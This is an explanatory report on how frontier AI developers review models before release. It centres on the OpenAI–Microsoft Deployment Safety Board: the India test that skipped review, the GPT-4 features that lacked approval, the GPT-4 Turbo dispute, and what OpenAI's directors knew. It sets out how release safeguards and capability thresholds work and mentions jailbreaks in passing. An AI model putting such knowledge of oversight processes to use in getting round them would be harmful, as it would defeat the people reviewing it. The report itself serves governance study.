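# Deployment review boards at frontier AI developers: what the public evidence shows

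## What is a deployment review board, and what counts as evidence about one?

A deployment review board is a group of people who examine a new AI model before its developer releases it. Depending on the company, the group may only advise, or it may have the power to approve or delay the release. These boards exist mostly at frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the main examples. Few of the groups have "board" in their name, and at Anthropic much of the work falls to one executive, so the wider term "deployment review body" fits better. It covers any committee or named officer whose review or approval a company requires before it releases a model.

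The companies created these boards themselves, wrote the rules and picked the members. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The boards still meet in private, so outsiders have to piece together what happened from policies, announcements, court testimony and press reports, which vary widely in their value as evidence.

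### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a set of tasks. The company's own staff may use the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. The last stage is external deployment, to the public.

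The usual place for a review is just before external deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lays out the steps:

1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. An internal group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to draw harmful help out of the model.
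3. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.
5. Company leadership decides. The recorded decision that a release may go ahead is the sign-off.

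OpenAI applies the full process only to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A small update to an old model will often not need the full process, so the number of releases and the number of reviews can be quite different.

Anthropic conducts its main review on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

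A review just before launch also comes too late for some risks, because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Four kinds of body

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a review board, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose processes date from 2021. In a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review, and that their teams prepared "detailed artefacts" for the board on how they had found, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own products. A partner company has reason to review the model carefully because its own reputation is at stake, but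 it also wants the model to sell.

An internal advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of people who work at the developer. The SAG's members are leaders from across the company. They can examine the models directly, but they are advising their own bosses.

At Anthropic, a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), approves development and deployment decisions under the company's policy. This makes it clear who made each decision, but the process depends heavily on one person's judgement and position in the company.

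Finally, a committee of the board of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can oversee releases from above the chief executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the SSC's chair. Directors outrank management, but they work part-time and learn about a model largely from the managers they oversee. In the same announcement, OpenAI made company leadership responsible for briefing the committee on safety tests for major releases.

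A company can have more than one of these at once, as OpenAI does with the SAG and the SSC.

### Advising, approving, delaying and vetoing

The SAG can only give advice, which others may ignore. OpenAI wrote that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster".

Approving a release means giving consent that the release requires. The RSO has this power on paper, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone else could give that consent if the RSO refused.

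To delay a release is to hold it until somebody has dealt with a problem. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the SAG makes recommendations to leadership, while the SSC can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI did not specify there who decides that a concern is resolved. If the committee decides, it can delay a release indefinitely, which is effectively a veto, but if management decides, the committee can only postpone the release until management considers the concern resolved.

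A body has a veto if it can refuse a release and nobody else in the company can overrule it. OpenAI's full board comes closest, since it may reverse leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a narrower version. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.

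Formal power and actual influence can differ. A chief executive may always follow an adviser who has no formal power, and directors may hold a veto for years without using it. A list of powers is therefore only a start, and how closely anyone examined a deployment is more interesting.

### Five questions about depth of scrutiny

1. What did the reviewers receive? A slide with a green tick on it supports a much shallower review than full test results with their known weaknesses. OpenAI asks for notable limitations in its Safeguards Reports. Anthropic sends its CEO and RSO the draft Risk Report along with the criticism that colleagues made of it.

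2. How long did they have? Neither company's policy contains a minimum number of days for the internal review. For comparison, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days.

3. Were they independent of the launch? OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Anthropic announced in October 2024, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would become RSO. The rules Anthropic later wrote for outside reviewers make a useful yardstick: no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. Hardly any insider could pass that test. That doesn't make insiders useless (they know the models best), but it does mean that their approval and an outsider's are different things.

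4. Did they ever change an outcome? A refusal is the obvious case. A postponement, an extra safeguard, another round of tests or a release to fewer customers also counts.

5. What record did they keep? OpenAI undertakes to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, it also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. The public gets less: a redacted Risk Report, or a system card, which is the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A good record can't make a hasty review careful, though it does let somebody find out later that it was hasty.

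### What the evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, strongest first, on one matter: what a review body did about a particular release.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review with access to internal records | Whether the records support the company's conclusion, or whether staff followed the procedure | Anything the company held back, or that nobody wrote down |
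| Sworn testimony | What a named witness saw or knew, with penalties for lying | Matters the lawyers never raised, or details the witness has forgotten |
| Reporting from internal documents | What people wrote at the time | Whether the documents are complete or typical |
| A company's account of its decision | That the company stands behind a version of events, including any lapses it admits | How hard the reviewers pressed, or which objections the company left out |
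| Anonymous sources | That a reporter found someone willing to make the claim | How much the source saw, and why the source spoke |
| Policy texts | Who held which power, and from what date | Whether anybody used it |

The sources in the middle of this ranking are close in strength. An email from the week of a launch can easily be better evidence than a witness's memory of the launch three years later, and several anonymous sources who agree may be better evidence than a vague press release. Policy texts rank first on the separate question of who had the right to do what.

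Even then, any claim that Anthropic kept or broke its rules has to use the version in force on the day, because Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of who decides on deployment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

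A company's statements about itself are most believable when they embarrass it. OpenAI stated in September 2024 that the SSC had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for its o1 model. This is decent evidence that a review took place and of what it covered, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long the directors spent or whether any of them objected. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, lists its own lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step, and so could have made a model look less capable than it was. A company has little reason to invent faults like these. Anthropic's judgement that they posed "minimal risk" deserves less weight, because the company was assessing itself.

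Press reports and company statements can also contradict each other. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI insisted that the team remained. An outsider without an internal document or a named witness can't settle such a dispute and should probably leave it open.

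Outside reviews are at the top of the table, but they cover only what the company asks reviewers to examine. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would mean that the right people received the right documents, though they could still have made a bad decision.

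### Thirty approvals in a row: an illustration

If a board has never refused a deployment, that is only weak evidence that it is a rubber stamp. Some made-up numbers show why.

Imagine a board that has approved 30 releases and refused none. Suppose every submission has the same chance p of a refusal, independently of the others. The chance of 30 straight approvals is then (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the board's true refusal rate could still be as high as roughly 10%. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials: 3/30.)

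Suppose a careful board refuses only 2% of the releases it reviews, because product teams know what it will object to and fix problems before submitting. Its chance of approving 30 releases in a row is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A purely formal board, which approves everything, is certain to produce the same run, so the run is only about 1.8 times as likely from the formal board as from the careful one. Someone who began at even odds should therefore move only to about 65% in favour of "formal". The careful board's chance of an unbroken run would not drop below 5% until the run reached 149 approvals.

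This result depends on the assumption that a careful board would refuse 2% of submissions. If it would refuse one in ten, the same 30 approvals would favour the formal board over the careful one by a factor of about 24, and suspicion would be reasonable. So anyone who argues from an unbroken run of approvals needs some reason to think that faulty models reach the board.

The assumption that approvals are independent is also generous. OpenAI anticipated that most deployments might need few safeguards beyond those already in place, and thirty approvals of closely related models behind the same safeguards may reflect only a few separate decisions. OpenAI also wants the SAG's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If the group is doing its job, the signs will mostly be occasional extra tests and tighter safeguards, which a count of approvals and refusals would miss.

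## What did the OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board do?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) examined OpenAI's most capable models before OpenAI or Microsoft released them. These included GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. Very little else about the board's routine work is public. Outsiders know it mainly through three episodes in 2022 and 2023, in which people at the two companies bypassed the board or gave conflicting accounts of what it had approved and what it needed to see.

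### Origin and remit

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019. OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. Microsoft built the models into products such as its Bing search engine and offered them to customers through its cloud service. A new model could therefore reach the public through either company, and a review of OpenAI's launches alone would have missed Microsoft's.

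Microsoft (2023) described the board in its October 26, 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit. When the two companies created the process, they expected to need a thorough check on safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) before each major release. A model above an agreed threshold had to go through the process before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means putting the model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing.

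The review included what Microsoft called "model capability discovery". Developers learn some of what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a reviewer has to ask whether the tests were good enough to find the dangerous abilities. Staff prepared files for the board that recorded attacks by testers and evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate", which left the staff some room to decide how much testing a model got. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, but it named only GPT-4 there.

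Neither company appears to have published the DSB's charter, membership, minutes, voting rules or thresholds. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether either company's representatives could block the other's releases, or what happened when the two sides disagreed.

Microsoft has been more open about another of its review programmes. Its *Governing AI* (2023) reports more than 600 reviews of "sensitive uses" of AI between July 2019 and May 2023. The company also reported turning down a deal with a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn cameras. For a synthetic voice product, the reviewers had the company limit who could buy it and require the speaker's consent. These cases show that the programme sometimes changed an outcome. No comparable count or example seems to be public for the DSB, so the evidence of what it did comes mostly from the three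 disputed episodes.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, in February 2023. It ran on several technologies, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a case study three months later, Microsoft said its staff had begun exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022. It said they had worked with OpenAI on extensive red teaming of a version without added safeguards, deliberately trying to make the model produce harmful output. More testers then red-teamed Bing itself before the company opened a limited preview.

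Microsoft wrote that the preview let it discover how people used and misused the new Bing before a broader release. For example, it learned that very long chats could make the chatbot repetitive or push it away from its intended tone, so it limited the length of conversations.

In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* drew attention to evidence that Microsoft had been publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" there in November 2022, and that similar problems were already visible. The people preparing the launch either never received the complaints from India or underestimated them. The case study mentions neither the DSB nor India, and a reader would probably assume that the preview was the public's first contact with the chatbot.

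It is still unclear which model the Indian users were talking to. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in late 2020. A chatbot with that name in November 2022 could have run on GPT-4 or a much older model.

The link to the DSB became public in June 2024, when the New York Times published Kevin Roose's article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*. Roose (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had heard from colleagues that Microsoft ran the Indian test without the DSB's approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out. His account was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

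After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its answer. It confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence on any of the three episodes, because the company had already denied the story in public and had good reason to stick to the denial. But Microsoft did not confirm Kokotajlo's claim that the board then did nothing. That claim still rests on what he heard.

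Shaw also said in the first reply that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023, although Microsoft had earlier dated the DSB's processes to 2021. Perhaps the companies had the process first and gave the board its final name or form later, but neither has explained this.

Under the wording Microsoft published in October 2023, the DSB should almost certainly have reviewed the test, because Microsoft had put an unreleased OpenAI model in front of people who worked for neither company. A possible defence is that a product team saw the test as one of the small experiments search companies constantly run on a fraction of their users. The rules that applied in November 2022 aren't public, so an outsider can't check whether they exempted small tests. Such an exemption would have been odd, because a developer knows least about a model the first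 time strangers use it.

The danger to users was probably modest. An early GPT-4 in a search engine could insult or mislead people, and Microsoft offered a descendant of the same system to a much larger public within months. The DSB's limited control over Microsoft is more worrying. Microsoft had access to the model and the servers to run it on, so its product teams could release it without waiting for the board's approval, as they did in this case.

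OpenAI's own conduct is less clear. Keach Hagey (2025), a Wall Street Journal reporter and biographer of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, wrote that the company's independent directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting. Windows Central repeated the point in an article about Altman's later dismissal, saying that Altman was present and did not share the information.

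Windows Central also wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations". This probably refers to the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, in which the company's top lawyer reportedly contradicted Altman, and not to a denial that the test took place. Microsoft has confirmed the test, so such a denial would be hard to sustain.

The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of that investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If that is right, OpenAI's managers knew about the test in advance, which would reflect well on their safety advice but make their failure to mention the test to the directors look worse.

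The claim about India may also be a mix-up with an older story. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* repeated a 2023 press report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about a different event, the Bing launch of February 2023. The India claim needs support from a document or a named witness before anyone relies on it.

### The GPT-4 features that lacked approval

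Another problem with the DSB arose in the same winter, when Altman told the directors that it had approved several planned additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documents. Hagey reported that there were three additions, all somewhat controversial, and that Toner found approval for only one.

Farrow and Marantz gave much the same account and named the most controversial features that had not been approved. One let customers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own examples), and the other used the model as a personal assistant.

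Fine-tuning and assistants that take actions would each need their own review, because a reviewer could learn fairly little about either from the approval of the basic GPT-4. A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its training to refuse certain requests, sometimes by accident. An assistant that sends messages or makes bookings can do harm that a chatbot can't do by producing text.

It is less clear what "not approved" meant. The DSB might have reviewed the two features and refused them, it might still have been reviewing them, or OpenAI's staff might not have submitted them yet. Only a refusal would show that the DSB had opposed a product team. If the reviews were unfinished, Altman could have been describing an expected approval as one already given, which would still have misled the directors.

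The story also doesn't show that OpenAI released anything without permission. The company announced only experimental access to GPT-4 fine-tuning in November 2023, almost a year after the meeting. The delay may have had technical or commercial causes, and no public document ties it to the DSB. The complaint here is about what Altman told the directors, unlike the complaint about India, where a model reached users without review.

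The episode also reflects slightly well on the DSB. Toner could find out which features had approval by requesting documents. So the board kept records, considered features of the same model separately, and did not automatically approve them as soon as a team wanted to discuss a launch. No one could have learned this much from the companies' own descriptions of the process.

Toner is the main witness, and the documents don't seem to be public. Some caution is warranted because Toner had voted to dismiss Altman before speaking about any of this in public. In 2024 Toner made a broader accusation, reported by Fast Company Middle East, that Altman had misled the directors on several occasions about the number of "formal safety processes" at OpenAI, and that the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The story about the features fits that accusation, but this adds little evidence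 because both come from Toner.

Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, replied publicly to Toner on the company's behalf. He said an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. His reply addresses the directors' motives but leaves open whether Altman had given them wrong information about the features a year earlier.

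Toner also gave a rare opinion of the quality of the reviews, in a recorded deposition that lawyers played in May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto understood this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test a model for safety.

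This is faint praise, but it suggests that the reviews improved and that the early ones were improvised, as one would expect when people were inventing tests for a new kind of system. Toner was a director and did not run the reviews, so she saw results and explanations but probably few of the tests.

### The argument over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023. It was cheaper than GPT-4, was trained on more recent data and could process much longer documents. Before the release, Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed whether the DSB had to review it.

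Murati described the conversation under oath in a video deposition that the jury saw on May 6, 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, The Verge).

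According to AI Directory, a website that summarises AI news, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, gave Murati a version that did not match Altman's, and she then sent the model through the board anyway.

Peters referred only to "a new AI model". A year earlier, Hagey had reported that Altman said the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the joint review, and that the company's top lawyer told Murati he had not said so. The two accounts match so closely that they almost certainly describe the same event.

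Murati's evidence is slightly narrower than the claim in Peters's article that Altman lied. She knew that Altman and Kwon had said different things, and concluded that Altman's statement was untrue. Altman might have invented the legal advice, but he might also have misunderstood a lawyer's remark or treated a casual opinion as a decision. Murati worked closely with both men and was better placed than any outsider to judge, but the evidence that their statements conflicted is stronger than the evidence that Altman meant to deceive.

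It was reasonable to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Only a model that crossed a capability threshold had to have one, and a model that is mainly a cheaper version of an approved one may not cross any new threshold. But GPT-4 Turbo was a new model on its first release, and the ability to process longer documents can make new kinds of misuse practical. An honest lawyer could have answered either way, so it mattered whether a lawyer had really been asked and what the answer was.

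Someone thought the legal department could settle this, which suggests a written obligation, perhaps in an agreement with Microsoft. Lawyers would have little to interpret if the DSB were only a voluntary practice. No public text confirms such an obligation.

Of the three episodes, this one had the most favourable outcome for the DSB, because the model was reviewed. That happened because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had said, checked with the lawyer and insisted on a review. A less senior employee might not have checked, or might have checked and kept quiet. The length of the review, the tests that the members saw and any changes they asked for all seem to be unpublished.

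Microsoft published its description of the DSB for the UK summit eleven days before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. The description presented the joint review to the government as an established safeguard. Around the same time, OpenAI's top executives were arguing over whether a major model had to go through that review. Microsoft may not have known about the argument.

### How many witnesses are there?

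Most of the coverage of these stories traces back to a few people, so the stories are less well supported than their wide coverage makes them look.

Murati is the source for the GPT-4 Turbo account. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, gathered evidence against Altman for the directors in 2023, and testified in 2025 that much of it came from Murati. Reporters who saw Sutskever's material were therefore often reading Murati's account second-hand. The court coverage also relies on her. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) took its account of the deposition from The Verge, and AI Directory also summarised Murati's testimony. A published statement from Kwon would be more useful than further articles of this kind.

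The account of the features depends mostly on Toner, supported by documents she saw. The India episode is the only one that a company admitted to against its own interest, so it is the only one whose central fact is hardly in dispute.

The New Yorker investigation had a much wider base, drawing on internal memos and, by Madhyamam's count, more than 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) names Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, as two of the people behind the memos. Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, before the companies set up the DSB's processes, so his memos can't be first-hand evidence about an approval in 2022 or 2023.

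Sworn testimony makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Murati repeated the GPT-4 Turbo story under oath, and her account agreed with the version Hagey had already published. But the witnesses gave their depositions in 2025, two or three years after the events. The Verge (2026) reported that the court had unsealed parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner and others before the trial. Such excerpts can easily omit answers that complicate a story.

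Musk's lawyers also had little reason to tell the jury about DSB reviews that went smoothly. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. On May 7, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the jury heard from a former safety employee, a former director and an expert on nonprofits, who each suggested that OpenAI was not fulfilling its mission.

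Murati had interests too, as the head of Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. But her testimony is a bit easier to believe because she criticised both Musk and Altman. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About "Hair-Raising" OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives and said that Altman had "undermined" her.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to hurt a competitor. That may well be true, but it doesn't change what Altman told Murati. Lopatto noticed that whenever one of Microsoft's lawyers questioned a witness, the question was some form of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" Microsoft ran the test in India, so its lawyers could not have used that question to distance the company from it.

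The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't clear Altman of the stories about the DSB. The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business, so a juror could have believed everything Murati and Toner said and still found against Musk.

### Does the board still exist?

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote about it in the present tense and expected the process "to evolve over time". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced its end.

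There are two hints that the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) has at least become less important. When OpenAI (2025) described its "structured oversight and decision making" in February 2025, it listed two of its own bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, but not the DSB. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership, including that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most valuable work. They didn't mention the DSB there either.

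Both hints are weak, because the first comes from OpenAI's description of its own structure and companies leave most of a contract out of the press release. The DSB could still be meeting under its old name, or the companies could have moved its work into other reviews or let it lapse. If the joint board is gone, Microsoft can still review the products it sells, but it may no longer have a formal say in what OpenAI releases to OpenAI's own customers.

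## What did OpenAI's directors know about releases before November 2023?

OpenAI's directors outranked everyone at the company who took part in the Deployment Safety Board's reviews, and could fire the chief executive, as they did in November 2023. But several of them have said they often heard about releases late or by accident, and found out about ChatGPT from Twitter.

### What the board could do

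OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under it to raise money. The nonprofit's board oversaw both. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the usual duties of nonprofit boards in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. According to The Mendocino Voice, he told the jury that directors oversee the officers but don't manage the organisation themselves. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of the directors' most important jobs, and that they may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

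Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's expert also described the nonprofit as powerful. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified that most charities he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own.

The directors took part in large business decisions. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. The board also considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. No witness seems to have described a similar vote on a product launch. The directors could presumably have demanded one, since they could replace the person who decided on launches.

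By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They had other jobs and spent little time at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. McCauley said in a video deposition that she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, but that it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

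### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner first described how the board found out: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim in her sworn deposition, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Lopatto reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. This led her to believe that Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors oversee the company.

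Two other directors supported her under oath. Zilis testified in person that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

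Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence would be weaker by itself. But Toner and McCauley have no such tie to Musk, and all three described what they themselves had or hadn't heard. So very probably nobody told the independent directors. "The board" is slightly misleading, though, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and almost certainly knew.

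OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because a chief executive could honestly have thought that ChatGPT, a new chat interface to an existing model, wasn't worth the board's time. In a public reply to Toner and McCauley in 2024, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project. It ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. By one employee's account, colleagues bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

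This defence explains fairly well why the board wasn't told about ChatGPT. It is a less convincing answer to Toner's complaint that the board was usually poorly informed, because one forgotten email wouldn't have made her used to being uninformed. The launch also raised new questions about misuse, even though the model was old, because a free chatbot reached many people who would never have used the earlier version for programmers.

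The directors did know something about the research. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), a podcast interview, Toner remembered seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about nine months before its release. So the independent directors had seen OpenAI's most powerful model months before the public did, and yet they didn't know that the company was about to release a chatbot based on a weaker one. (The news site Local News Matters (2026) wrote that the launch Toner hadn't known about was "ChatGPT-4", but this is probably a slip for ChatGPT.)

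### How information reached the directors

Altman was the directors' main official source of information. Toner testified that Altman did not give them "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, Local News Matters reported. They got other information more haphazardly. An employee's remark in a hallway alerted a director to the test in India, and Toner had to ask for the documents to learn which GPT-4 features lacked approval.

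Fear may explain why more employees didn't speak up. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Toner said that many people had bad things to say about "this powerful person" but were afraid of what would happen if they said them. Anyone who expected that person to stay in power had good reason to keep quiet. Toner was giving an opinion, not sworn testimony, and she had voted to fire Altman, but Sutskever's behaviour fits her account fairly well.

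Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023 after the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked for evidence. His sworn account is in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025. He didn't feel able to raise the matter at an ordinary board meeting, and he sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

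The memo is weaker evidence about release reviews than its length suggests. In the section on the DSB, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the lawyer Jason Kwon's opinion. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever never asked Kwon about the accusation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He said the experience had taught him that first-hand knowledge is important.

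Murati had first-hand knowledge, because she had spoken to both Altman and Kwon. But in her deposition she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She complained that he made her job harder, and the jury heard no claim from her that he wanted to release a dangerous model.

Two of the six directors have testified about GPT-4 Turbo, a major release from their last month together on the board, but their testimony doesn't establish whether it had the required review. Local News Matters reported Toner's testimony that OpenAI released the model without one and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Sutskever said under oath that he didn't know. According to AI Directory's summary of Murati's testimony, however, she sent the model through the DSB anyway. Her account is probably the better one because she was closest to the decision, but the DSB's own records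 would be needed to confirm it.

Directors also took a risk when they criticised the company. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safety rules). Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed removing Toner, and that he supported it at one point. He thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. McCauley accused Altman of lying to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

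The board was supposed to supervise Altman, and a chief executive who can help push out a director has some power over the people supervising him. This is true even though it's understandable that a chief executive would object to a director criticising the company in print.

### The dismissal and the law firm's review

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Four of the six directors, the smallest possible majority, voted to dismiss him: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Sutskever had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it wasn't feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

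Toner cited a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to oversight as grounds for the dismissal. McCauley similarly said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Neither described the dismissal as an attempt to stop a particular release. Toner had said in the Clearer Thinking interview that the popular story of "safety versus progress" was "not at all connected to reality".

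Employees threatened to resign, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony that one of his conditions for returning was that the old board leave and be replaced by a "stable" one that "would work with me". D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Taylor and Summers joined him.

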